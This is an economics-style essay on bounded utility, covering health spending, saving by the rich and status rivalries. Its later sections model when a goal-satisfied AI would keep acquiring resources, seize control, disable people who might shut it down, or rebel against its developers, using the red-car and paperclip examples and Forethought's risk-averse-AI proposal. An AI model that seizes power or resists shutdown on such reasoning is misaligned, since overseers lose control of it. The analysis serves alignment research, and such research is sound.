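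Economists have several other explanations for the long rise, and each would make it weaker evidence of what people want. One is William Baumol's "cost disease". Productivity grows slowly in labour-intensive work like nursing, but hospitals must still raise wages to keep their staff, so care becomes more expensive relative to other things. Another is insurance. Insured patients pay little for each extra treatment, so they may accept treatments worth much less than they cost. Many economists emphasise new medical technology. Hall and Jones answer that nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and that people invent such treatments partly because longer life has become more valuable. They also point out that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, although these countries pay for care in very different ways.

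Ageing also raises health spending because older people need more care, although populations age partly because health care works. *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler, 2023) finds that ageing pushed the share up during the slowdown, but was more than offset by the after-effects of the 2008 recession, slower growth in medical prices, and a shift towards innovations that save money. A later version of the study, *Health-Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith and Newhouse, 2026), attributes 43% of the growth in American health spending between 1970 and 2019 to income and 35% to medical technology. Income therefore explains much of the growth, as Hall and Jones thought, but less than half of it.

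Cutler and Klarnet note that the slowdown is surprising under all the common theories, including the theory that health is a luxury. They attribute about 24% of it to slower price growth and 21% to technology that saves money, such as drugs that prevent heart attacks. Weaker demand, partly because patients pay more themselves and insurers impose more restrictions, accounts for between a tenth and a quarter.

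The part about prices doesn't fit the worked example. There, if the price of care halved, the person would buy twice as much and spend the same. American spending fell below the forecast as price growth slowed, which suggests either that extra care adds less and less to life, or that insurers and public programmes don't choose as the person in the model would. The slowdown is good evidence against a steady rise to 30%. It is weaker evidence against the idea that years become more valuable as other wants are met, because that idea implies higher spending only if money can still buy more years.

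### If life has a maximum length

Hall and Jones recognise this condition, writing that if it were technologically impossible to live past 100, health spending would stop rising at that point. The table compares the original example with two in which nobody can live longer than 100 years. In one, life lengthens as before until it reaches 100 years. In the other, it approaches 100 years following 100 × h/(1 + h). One unit of lifetime utility is a year of life at the highest possible enjoyment.

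| Income | No limit: health's share | Lifetime utility | Hard limit: health's share | Lifetime utility | Gradual limit: health's share | Lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44% | 63 | 44% | 63 | 44% | 64 |
| 28 | 64% | 96 | 46% | 93 | 48% | 87 |
| 2,080 | 95% | 271 | 0.6% | just under 100 | 50% | just under 100 |

At an income of 9, the three people are hard to tell apart. As income rises, health's share of spending under the hard limit peaks at about 60% and then shrinks towards zero, because 12.9 units a year buys the longest possible life. Under the gradual limit, the share settles at half because both goals approach their ceilings at the same speed. In both cases lifetime utility can never exceed 100, so more money eventually adds little.

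The original result can hold even if years aren't equally valuable. Hall and Jones also consider lifetime utility of the form x^α × u(c), where x is the length of life and α can be close to zero, so that later years add less and less. If α is ½, health in the example takes 47% of income when consumption is 10 and 91% when it is 100. Diminishing returns to years slow the shift towards health, which stops only if there is a ceiling.

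### Gambling survival for growth

A person whose yearly utility is bounded should be reluctant to risk death for a higher income, and the same reasoning applies to societies. In a 2016 paper, Jones argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow economic growth or redirect research towards technologies that save lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) applies the argument to AI that could speed up growth but might also cause human extinction.

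In the simpler of two models, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. Another year of use is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the risk, which is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption.

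With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high, so society would use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, which makes utility bounded, the ratio reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. Society would then stop using the AI after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society wouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

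The second model has a single gamble at the outset. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that a planner maximising total welfare would accept. Utility is logarithmic when relative risk aversion is 1, so it is very nearly logarithmic in the first row.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, and half the death rate |
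|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When relative risk aversion is 2, Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum possible yearly utility. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, their average over the future, with later years discounted, would be about 93% of the maximum. Infinite consumption could add only the remaining 7%, which is why someone might turn it down over an 8% risk.

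The last two columns assume that AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Jones says this benefit is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both affect the chance of being alive. The ceiling on yearly utility doesn't limit the value of extra years, so a planner who would accept very little risk of extinction for greater wealth would accept a risk of more than 25% for longer lives.

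A planner who discounts the future less would risk more for a lower death rate but less for higher consumption. In one of Jones's examples, the total discount on the future, including deaths and births, is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with the lower death rate. The lower discount makes the whole future worth 11 times as much, so the planner would accept a 91% chance of extinction to get the lower death rate. The planner would accept only a 3% chance of extinction for infinite consumption without the lower death rate.

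Many people will see that 91% as an objection to the welfare function. One possible reason, Jones notes, is that the planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, whereas many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which might be better than either accepting or refusing the gamble.

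### Bounded years and unlimited time

Lifetime utility is the value of each year multiplied by the number of years. In the original example, each year is worth at most 1, but the number of years has no limit, so lifetime utility has no limit either, although doubling a long life takes about 32 times the resources.

A hard limit on lifespan makes a large difference to what a person would give up for a higher income. Suppose the person must give up a millionth of a year at full enjoyment for each unit of income. Someone with a hard limit of 100 years stops at an income of about 10,000, while someone without a limit goes on to about 700 million. With an income of 28, the person without a limit would also stake everything, including their life, on a one-in-a-thousand chance of an income of about 10^16. The person limited to 100 years would refuse a gamble at those odds, however large the prize.

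The same thing can happen to an agent whose goal looks modest. Suppose an AI scores 1 for each day a certain room stays at 21 degrees, and can't score more than that in a day. If it maximises its total score, that total has no ceiling unless the number of days is limited, and the AI would value resources that let it keep the room warm for longer. If it maximised its *average* score per day instead, it would gain nothing from further days once it had a perfect record.

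Discounting also caps the total value. If the AI discounts the future at 1% a year and counts a perfect year as 1, then T perfect years are worth 100 × (1 − e^(−T/100)), which approaches 100 as T grows. This is the exponential curve from the first section, with years in place of resources.

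## Why the rich keep accumulating

Someone who has met most of their wants and can't buy a much longer life has little left to spend money on, yet very rich people usually go on getting richer. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, gives the example of Bill Gates, whose fortune the press then put at $40 billion. At a return of 10% a year, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day to stop it growing. He would also have had to spend it on things like meals, travel and services, because houses, paintings and sports teams are assets, and buying them mostly changes the form of a fortune.

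### How much the rich save

Economists long doubted that the rich save a larger share of their income. In the 1950s Milton Friedman pointed out that the top earners in any one year include many people having an unusually good year, who save the extra income for worse years. High earners would then seem to save a larger share even if everybody saved the same share of their lifetime income.

In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) tried to avoid this problem. They sorted American households aged 30 to 59 by estimated lasting income, which they predicted from past earnings, later earnings, education or spending. They then estimated each group's median saving rate in three surveys. The table uses the survey with the most rich households. Saving here means the growth in a household's wealth between 1983 and 1989, including gains on houses and shares.

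| Income group | Saving rate, ranked by average income in 1982 and 1988 | Saving rate, ranked by 1988 income as predicted from 1982 income |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1% | 2% |
| Middle fifth | 11% | 11% |
| Highest fifth | 24% | 25% |
| Top 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Top 1% | 51% | 46% |

The figures for the top 1% could easily be off by 20 points either way. When Dynan and colleagues used the value of a household's cars to predict its income, the top 1% saved 36% and the top 5% about 50%. But the general pattern held with nearly every method they tried.

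*Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compares the wealth of American households aged 48 to 62 in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. Wealth here includes pensions and future Social Security benefits, which raises the figures most for poorer households. In the bottom six tenths by lifetime earnings, the typical household owned about a quarter of what it had earned. In the top 2%, the typical household owned slightly more than it had earned. Without unrealised gains on assets, the top figure falls to 71%, still more than three times the figure for the bottom six tenths.

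Those gains matter more in Norway, where tax records cover everyone's wealth. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, find that nearly all households with positive wealth save about 7% of their income, not counting capital gains. When capital gains are included, the wealthiest 1% save 35%. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding", because rich households own assets that rise in value and don't sell them. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, likewise attributes over 80% of the saving of the wealthiest tenth of Americans to capital gains, using a survey that reaches few of the very richest.

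Llanes and colleagues reply that ranking people by wealth mixes those who are getting rich with retired people and young heirs. Among Norwegians aged 30 to 59, the wealthiest do save more, even when capital gains are excluded. Still, leaving a capital gain unspent is weaker evidence of an appetite for wealth than cutting spending, because it may result from inertia or the cost of selling a house or firm.

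### Wealth as a luxury

In the standard life-cycle model, people save while they work in order to spend later. Carroll simulated a version in which people also save against bad luck, and then made them much more patient. The richest simulated households still owned far less than the real top 1%. They were also spending down their wealth quite fast by age 80, unlike the real ones. A retired person who only wanted to spend their money could buy an annuity, which pays an income for life and leaves nothing behind. The average American household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuity-like forms (counting Social Security and the family home), compared with about 10% for the richest 1%.

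Carroll therefore put wealth into the utility function:

U = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (s + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α)

Here c is what a person consumes over their lifetime and s is the wealth they keep. The marginal utility of consumption is 1/c^ρ and that of wealth is 1/(s + γ)^α, so ρ and α set how fast each falls. (When either is 1, its term in the utility function is a logarithm.) A positive γ keeps the first dollar of wealth from being infinitely valuable, so poor people spend everything they have. If ρ is larger than α, wealth is a luxury, and the share of resources that people keep rises towards 100% as they get richer.

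In Carroll's example, ρ is 2 and α and γ are both 1, so the two marginal utilities are equal when c² = s + 1.

| Lifetime resources | Consumed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

The slower-saturating goal comes to dominate here, as it does in the agent with two power-law goals. This doesn't require a strong love of money. If the wealth term had only a ten-thousandth of its weight, the person would consume everything up to 100 units, but would keep half of about 20,000 units and 99% of about 100 million. Carroll writes that "even a modest amount of greed will suffice" if it fades more slowly than the pleasure of consuming.

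The wealth term can take several of the five shapes. It is a straight line if α is 0, a logarithm if α is 1, and the hyperbolic curve if α is 2. As with other ways of dividing a budget, you can't tell from a person's saving whether their utility has a ceiling. If a second person has a ρ of 4 and an α of 2, as for the two power-law goals, the marginal utilities are equal when c⁴ = (s + 1)². This is the same condition as before, so it gives the same table, but both terms are now bounded. If each unit of resources required giving up a millionth of a unit of utility, the second person would stop accumulating at about 1,030 units and the first at about a million.

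### A floor under the value of money

The economist Yoshiyasu Ono makes a stronger assumption in the models of stagnation he has developed since the 1990s. He assumes that the marginal utility of money (or, in later versions, of wealth) falls as people get more of it, but never below some positive floor. At high enough levels, the utility of holding it therefore rises in a straight line, without limit.

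For example, suppose the marginal utility of consumption is again 1/c², and another unit of money is always worth at least 1/10,000 of a unit of utility. Then nobody will consume more than 100 units, because beyond that point they would rather keep the money.

This can cause trouble for a whole economy, because sellers earn nothing from money that people hold on to. Suppose firms could supply every household with 120 units of goods, but each household stops at 100. A sixth of the economy's capacity is then idle. In textbooks, prices fall until people's money is worth enough that they buy all 120 units. That works with Carroll's logarithm. A household that consumes 100 units and holds 9,999 in money would want to consume 120 once its money was worth 14,399, so prices would have to fall by about 31%. With Ono's floor, no fall in prices is large enough, because extra money never becomes less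 valuable to its owner. Falling prices also make it more attractive to wait. In Ono's models, weak demand and unemployment can therefore last indefinitely.

A taste for wealth has milder effects in other models. *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Zou, 2021) finds that this taste lowers real interest rates and makes consumption more unequal.

There is little direct evidence for a floor. If one exists, the consumption of very rich people should eventually stop rising, whereas in Carroll's example it keeps rising by about 0.5% for every 1% increase in resources. Slides from a masterclass at ABFER, an Asian research network in finance and economics, cite Ludwig Straub's finding that consumption rises less than proportionally with people's average income. This finding fits both theories, as long as nobody has reached Ono's limit.

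### Other reasons to save

Most saving by the rich doesn't seem to be for their children, though large inheritances do happen. When a 1992 survey asked the richest 1% of Americans for their most important reason to save, only 2% said it was to leave an inheritance, and only 4% listed it among their top five. If inheritance were the main motive, childless people should save less, and they don't seem to. Carroll found that 23% of wealthy elderly people with children had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with essentially none of those without. The childless group was small, but Dynan and colleagues also found no sign that working-age households with children save more.

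Precaution explains even less of the saving at the top. In a simulation by Dynan and colleagues, uncertainty about income and medical bills raised the saving rate of working-age households to 30% for those on low incomes but only 17% for those on high incomes, because the same hospital bill is a bigger threat to a poor family. The simulation matched the real pattern, in which high-income households save at higher rates, only when it included a public safety net that made it pointless for the poor to save. Dynan and colleagues think that precaution and bequests together may explain why most old people hold on to their money, but that the saving rates of the top few per cent are hard to explain unless people care about bequests or about wealth itself.

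Many rich people own businesses, and an owner may leave profits in the firm because they earn more there than anywhere else. This can't be the only reason the rich keep accumulating, since Dynan and colleagues excluded everyone who ran a business worth $5,000 or more and found that the top 5% still saved 49% of their income. But it is a large part of the explanation in Norway. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer and colleagues, 2026) followed households there for 26 years. The wealthiest 0.1% had saved between 35% and 85% of their income, depending on their age and counting capital gains. A quarter of those in their early fifties had started out with debts, and most had grown rich through private businesses. Another quarter had already been in the top 0.1% in their mid-twenties.

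Hubmer and colleagues then tested five standard models of inequality, based on factors such as patience, bequests, lucky investments and superstar salaries. Four of the five could match how unequally wealth is spread, but none could match how both groups had built their fortunes. A sixth model, which combined talented entrepreneurs with preferences like Carroll's, did much better. The entrepreneurs' high returns explain the new fortunes. The old families earn only moderately good returns, so the model needs a taste for wealth to explain why they save so much. Hubmer and colleagues chose the sixth model's parameters to fit these patterns, so its success is encouraging but isn't an independent test.

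Habit could also play a part. People judge their consumption partly by what they are used to, so someone whose income has just multiplied may be content for years with a modest house and save the rest. The newly rich Norwegians did save at higher rates than the old families, as this would predict. But people should eventually get used to being rich, and families that have been rich for decades still save more than other people.

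### Wanting wealth or what it does

Carroll's function doesn't require anyone to love money for its own sake. Rich people also talk about power, status, philanthropy and the satisfaction of doing a job well. The oil billionaire H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score", and the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt thought that giving away his surplus would mean giving away control. Carroll argues that all these motives lead to practically the same saving, so one wealth term can represent any of them. The quotations are weak evidence, since rich people have good reasons to describe their motives flatteringly, and a few have reasons to boast.

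Economists can often ignore why someone accumulates wealth, but the motive strongly affects what would satisfy that person. Suppose three people have the same fortune and keep adding to it in the same way. One wants to wipe out malaria, one wants to control a company, and one just likes having a high net worth. If somebody else wipes out malaria, the first person loses the reason to save, unless he or she takes on another disease. The second would happily swap half the fortune for shares with extra votes. The third would accept money that could never be spent, which would be worthless to the other two.

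Only the third person has wealth as a goal in itself. For the others, the wealth term summarizes what resources can do for goals that Carroll left out of the model, and it plateaus if all of those goals do. The term may also include ordinary enjoyment, because Carroll counts only things that people use up as consumption and so treats the pleasure of living on an estate or owning a football club as a benefit of wealth. High saving among the rich is therefore good evidence that they still have uses for money when they have all the meals and holidays they want, but it doesn't show that any one of those uses is insatiable.

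### Outranking a rival

Keynes suspected that relative needs, such as the desire for status, might be insatiable. A person can get only limited satisfaction from being ahead of the neighbours, but two people who both want to be ahead can use up any amount of resources competing.

The standard model of such a rivalry comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two people compete for a prize worth P dollars. One spends x and the other spends y, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total. The first person can expect to gain

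P × x/(x + y) − x

Another dollar raises this person's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it is worth spending as long as P × y/(x + y)² is more than 1. The two are in the same position, so they end up spending the same amount. When y equals x, another dollar stops being worth spending at P/(4x) = 1, so each spends P/4. For a prize of $100, each spends $25 and has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent $1. With ten equal rivals, total spending rises from half of the prize to 90% of it.

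The $25 limit exists only because each person's next dollar would add more utility if spent on other goals. Suppose coming first is worth 1 unit of utility and another unit of resources spent on other goals would add λ. Each person then spends 1/(4λ) on the rivalry. As the other goals saturate, λ falls towards zero and this amount grows without limit. In the table, two identical agents have the slow and fast power-law goals from earlier and also want to outrank each other.

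| Resources of each agent | Spent on the two ordinary goals | Spent on the rivalry | Rivalry's share | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 11% | 50% |
| about 38 | about 13 | 25 | 66% | 50% |
| 2,610 | 110 | 2,500 | 96% | 50% |
| about 25 million | 10,100 | 25 million | 99.96% | 50% |

If the ordinary goals have plateaus and the agents have reached them, λ is exactly zero, and each agent spends the rest of its resources on the rivalry. This is true even if luck plays a much larger part in who wins. If spending had so little effect on the outcome that each person would put only $2.50 into the contest for $100, two agents with no other use for their resources would still spend all of them.

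This accumulation depends on the rival's response. Against someone who always spends 100 units, the chance of winning is x/(100 + x), the hyperbolic curve from the first section. An agent that gives up a millionth of a unit of utility for each unit of resources would stop at 9,900. If the rival reasons the same way, both go on to 250,000, and if the sacrifice per unit falls to a billionth, both go on to 250 million. So a bounded goal can make demand for resources grow as fast as a logarithmic goal would, even though neither agent gets any closer to satisfying it.

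Looking at each agent's goals separately would therefore miss part of the danger. Either agent could be satisfied alone, since without a rival the smallest effort is enough to come first, but they can't both be satisfied. Each also benefits from its rival's losses, because halving the rival's spending improves its chances exactly as much as doubling its own. A truce becomes less attractive as the agents get richer. The two people competing for $100 would both gain by agreeing to spend a dollar each, but agents whose other goals are completely met would gain nothing from such a deal, because they have no other use for what they would save.

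This depends on how the goal compares the agent with others. Someone who wants to be the best chess player in the village has a finite number of rivals and perhaps a finite amount of training to do. Someone who wants to be richer than anybody else is competing over resources themselves. Carroll notes that, in data on household saving, the wish to be richest would look almost the same as a love of wealth for its own sake. The two motives should produce different attitudes to taxes. A tax that took half of every large fortune would leave the ranking unchanged, so people who cared only about rank would have little reason to mind it.

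### Giving it away and stopping work

Some rich people behave as if they had enough. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, and Gates announced in 2025 that he would give away virtually all of his within twenty years. Such giving is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich value wealth above everything else. It fits more easily with Carroll's model, in which the wealth term can stand for what a person hopes to do with the money as a philanthropist. Giving also doesn't show that a person's wants are satiated, since a donor who hopes to end poverty could use far more money than anybody has.

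According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Louis Kaplow has observed that people often leave money to charity when they die, even though giving it earlier would have let them enjoy the giving and claim an income tax deduction. Waiting makes sense if they enjoy having the money or worry about needing it.

Retirement is better evidence of having enough, because working takes time that a rich person could spend on something else. Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, but kept working after reaching it. Carnegie eventually sold his business at 65. A rich person who retires but leaves the fortune invested no longer gives up time to get richer, but still accepts gains that take no work. We would expect this behavior if extra money was worth only a little to them.

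Carroll suspects that most people would save like the very rich if they had as much money. The evidence can't really support that, because the very rich are a selected group. Someone who sells a business for a few million dollars at 40 and spends the rest of their life gardening will probably never reach the top 0.1%, so a study of the people who did will mostly leave out those who decided they had enough. Hubmer and colleagues partly allow for this by also following households forward from their starting wealth, and they find that those who start out richer go on to save more.

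## Spending on certainty and defence once a goal is met

An agent whose goals have plateaus may keep using resources after reaching them, because it may doubt that it has reached them or that it will stay there. Similarly, people who have all the money they want may still spend some of it on locks and insurance. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is for one particular car to be red. Painting the car takes a few litres of paint, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI could still use more energy to make extra sure that the car is red and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

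In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a similar agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips, such as ten, and keeps checking its count. It might have miscounted, or its memory of making them might be false, so checking once more always seems better than stopping. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, Bostrom calls the general problem "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, to people's detriment.

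### A plateau in the world but not in expected utility

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't. More paint adds nothing once the car is red, so the goal has a plateau. But the agent chooses between plans by their expected utility, which here is the probability that the car is red. If that probability is 99%, anything that raises it to 99.1% is an improvement. V(W) is now the highest probability the agent can reach with W, and it has a plateau only if, beyond some amount, more resources can't raise that probability any further.

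How fast V approaches 1 depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check finds and fixes nine in ten of the mistakes that earlier checks missed. The chance of a mistake falls to 0.1% after one check and 0.01% after two, so V approaches 1 exponentially. If each check requires giving up a billionth of a unit of utility, the agent stops after seven. Reducing that amount a thousandfold adds only three checks.

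But repeated checks often share a weakness. A camera that mistakes orange for red will do so every time, and an agent with false memories may also falsely remember checking them. It would need new kinds of instruments, and its doubt might shrink much more slowly. If the chance of error with W units of resources is 1/W (1% with 100 units), V follows a hyperbolic curve. The agent would stop acquiring resources at about 32,000 units if each unit required giving up a billionth of a unit of utility, and at a million units if it required giving up a trillionth. A goal with a plateau can therefore produce either kind of endless but bounded appetite for resources.

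A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, so that they wouldn't use up the world's resources to be very sure of a result. This would reduce what an AI would give up for certainty, but wouldn't by itself stop it from taking resources it could get without giving anything up.

### What certainty is worth

If the remaining chance of failure is 1%, all the resources in the universe can raise the agent's chance of success by at most one percentage point. The agent takes them if doing so has no downside, but if it has to gamble for them, Tarsney's limit on what a nearly satisfied agent will risk applies. If seizing control of the world would guarantee a red car, and a failed attempt would guarantee that the car wasn't red, the agent would try only if the attempt's chance of success was above 99%.

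This restraint depends on how much a failed attempt would damage the goal. If an AI's goal was to paint a car red and it has done so, the car will stay red even if a failed attempt gets the AI switched off, so that risk gives it little reason to hold back.

| Chance that the car is red after a failed attempt | Chance of success the agent needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 50% |
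| 99% | any chance at all |

An agent that has finished its work may have very little to lose from being caught. An agent that wants ten new paperclips *every year* is easier to deter, because it would lose all the later ones if it were shut down. If it expects to succeed in 99.99% of the next thousand years, perfect certainty would add only a tenth of a successful year on average, while a 1% risk of immediate shutdown would take away about ten years.

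A more capable agent has a better chance of seizing power, but it may also be better at telling whether its car is red. Whether greater ability makes it more dangerous depends on which falls faster, the chance that an attempt to seize power would fail or the chance of the mistake that the attempt would prevent.

### Goals that have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an agent that wants its car to stay red for ever might prepare for distant aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Even a tiny yearly risk matters greatly to such an agent. If the chance of losing the car for good is one in a million each year, the car has a 99.99% chance of surviving a century, but only about a e^(−1000), or 5 × 10^(−435), chance of surviving a billion years.

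The table compares three ways of scoring the goal. In the first, the agent gets 1 if the car stays red for a billion years, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets credit for each of those years until it loses the car. In the third, it also discounts the future at 1% a year. The column shows the most that better protection could still add, as a share of the maximum score.

| Yearly risk | Chance of an unbroken billion years | Average share of the billion years | Most that protection could add, with discounting |
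|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically 0 | 0.1% | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 | 10% | 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 37% | 63% | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 95% | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% | 99.5% | 1 part in a billion |

Without discounting, the agent has a strong reason to keep adding protection until the yearly risk is well below one in a billion, and it may gamble to get that protection. If it must keep its goal met for a billion unbroken years and faces a yearly risk of one in a million, it has almost no chance of succeeding, so it would risk everything it has for a one-in-a-million chance of nearly perfect defences. Capping utility at 1 makes an agent cautious only when it already expects to do well.

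Discounting at 1% a year makes the distant aliens irrelevant, because an event a million years away has a weight of e^(−10,000). It has much less effect on nearer threats. If there is a 10% chance each year that people will repaint the car for good, the discounting agent expects to lose about 91% of the maximum score, so it still has reason to guard against them.

A deadline can remove the incentive altogether, but the wording matters. J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that hoarding resources would only delay the milk. That is true until the AI delivers it. Afterwards the AI could still gain by checking, because if it had somehow failed, late milk would be better than none. "Within the next ten minutes" avoids this, since nothing the AI does after ten minutes can make any difference. (An AI that wasn't sure its clock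 was right would still have a very slight reason to carry on.)

### When other agents can respond

An agent's efforts to secure a goal can also endanger it. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's forum essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) suggests that an agent with a modest target might make small requests that people are likely to grant, rather than try to take over the world and arouse opposition. But an agent that expects people to shut it down may think it must disable them first to meet even a modest target.

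Whether seizing resources or leaving people alone better protects the agent's goal depends on the probabilities. Suppose people have a 2% chance of ruining the goal if the agent leaves them alone. If it seizes resources, there is a 50% chance that they attack, and one attack in ten ruins the goal. Seizing resources then carries a 5% risk, so leaving people alone is safer. If the agent becomes strong enough to lose only one attack in a hundred, the risk falls to 0.5% and seizing resources becomes safer. People could make leaving them alone the safer choice again by becoming less likely to interfere with a harmless goal, but they would have to convince the agent that they had.

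An agent whose utility has a ceiling but no floor has more to lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have roughly the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), so that developers can pay them to cooperate. In one example, an AI wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones, and w is the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. Its utility can't go above 1, but 2,000 red paperclips would lower it to about minus 485 million. The AI would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of those 2,000 red ones.

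This AI can prefer to cooperate even when rebelling would make a disaster less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it enough to make 394 blue paperclips. These would offset only a fifth of the red ones but remove 98% of the lost utility, because each paperclip matters enormously when things are that bad. For the AI, cooperating is therefore about as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full disaster, which is slightly better than the 10% chance it would face by rebelling.

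The AI might also want control because human decisions have unpredictable long-run effects on the number of paperclips. Forethought calculates that this adds very little to the incentive to rebel. In an example where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, developers must offer the AI enough for 392.95 paperclips to prevent a rebellion without this uncertainty, and at most 393.18 with it. The uncertainty worsens the outcome by the same factor whether the AI rebels and fails or cooperates and isn't paid, and the AI is slightly more likely to fail if it rebels than to go unpaid if it cooperates.

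A reader of the essay objected that an adversary could make extra resources exponentially valuable to the AI within some range. For example, the AI might have to fight aliens who love red paperclips, and every red paperclip it destroyed would prevent an exponentially growing harm. The author replied that the marginal value of resources would still fall. If each dollar destroys one red paperclip, each additional dollar is worth about 1% less than the one before.

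The reader conceded this but offered a better argument, based on thresholds in war. If the winner takes everything, resources are almost worthless until they give the AI a realistic chance of winning, when they suddenly become very valuable. The author agreed that an AI that could avoid disaster only by winning an all-out war would value resources by how much they improved its chances. But the author thought that even a fairly small probability that resources could soften the disaster in some other way would make the AI cautious again.

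This reply holds when the odds of victory are low, but not when they are good. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that $400 would soften the disaster, and that otherwise only victory would help. It would keep the $400 rather than stake it on a 5% chance of victory, but it would stake it on a 50% chance. The break-even point is just under 10%. Also, once the AI has secured the $400, it has nothing left to spend on except winning the war.

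An adversary could also threaten the AI directly. The reader imagined a foreign power that says it will destroy the AI's data centres unless the AI secretly helps it take over the world. The author thinks the AI would usually refuse, because it cares about which choice makes disaster less likely, and its developers can watch it more closely than the adversary can. The developers can also cut off its pay, and they might have staged the threat as a test. The reader answered that some threats, such as launching red paperclips into space and then starting a nuclear war, would do damage that pay could not repair. The author suggested that developers could offer extra pay for reporting threats, which would help only if the AI could report them in time.

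The reader also pointed out that the developers are a continuing danger to the AI, because they might cut it off by mistake or after a change in politics. Over many years, this danger could exceed the risk of a single escape attempt. The author replied that a CARA agent of this kind cares about little beyond its next $400. It would earn that in 40 days at $10 a day, and even a 5% yearly risk of losing everything is only about half a per cent over 40 days. This is a good reply for an agent that values money in this way, but it doesn't apply to one that wants its car to stay red for a billion years.

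### Ways to make an agent stop

One remedy is for the agent to ignore very small chances. *Anti-Pascaline agent* describes an agent that compares complete plans for its future decisions and disregards each plan's best and worst outcomes, up to a probability ε at each end. If ε is 1%, any plan that gives the car at least a 99% chance of being red counts as certain to succeed. Expected utility then plateaus at 99%, so the agent gains nothing by raising the chance to 99.9%.

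But the incentive is stronger just below the cut-off, where going from 98.9% to 99% is worth eleven times as much as it would be without the rule. The rule also doesn't help with goals that must last, because the total risk over a billion years is far above 1%. If the agent applied the rule to each year separately, it would ignore a one-in-a-million risk every year and almost certainly lose the car.

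Another remedy is to cap *expected* utility. Readers of Armstrong's essay discuss an agent that wants nine paperclips. If it caps the expected number at nine, it would be content with a one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, which averages ten. If it instead counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome, it rejects that gamble but goes back to trying to become more certain. It could avoid both problems by counting at most nine in each outcome and accepting any plan whose average count is at least 8.9.

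A satisficer accepts any plan above a target, and that plan could include building a maximiser, just as a lazy person might build a hard-working servant. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer may even turn itself into a maximiser, since that is often an easy way to meet the target. A reader illustrates this with Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show where she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns that down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she turns herself into one. Other readers answered that Sally wouldn't need to do this if she could choose her whole strategy in advance and stick to it.

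An agent required to stay above its target forever might blind itself as soon as it reached the target, because then no bad news could lower its expectations. Another suggestion is to add an upper limit, so that the agent wants an expected number of paperclips between eight and eleven. It would then avoid becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. But an even chance of 20 paperclips or none would also satisfy it.

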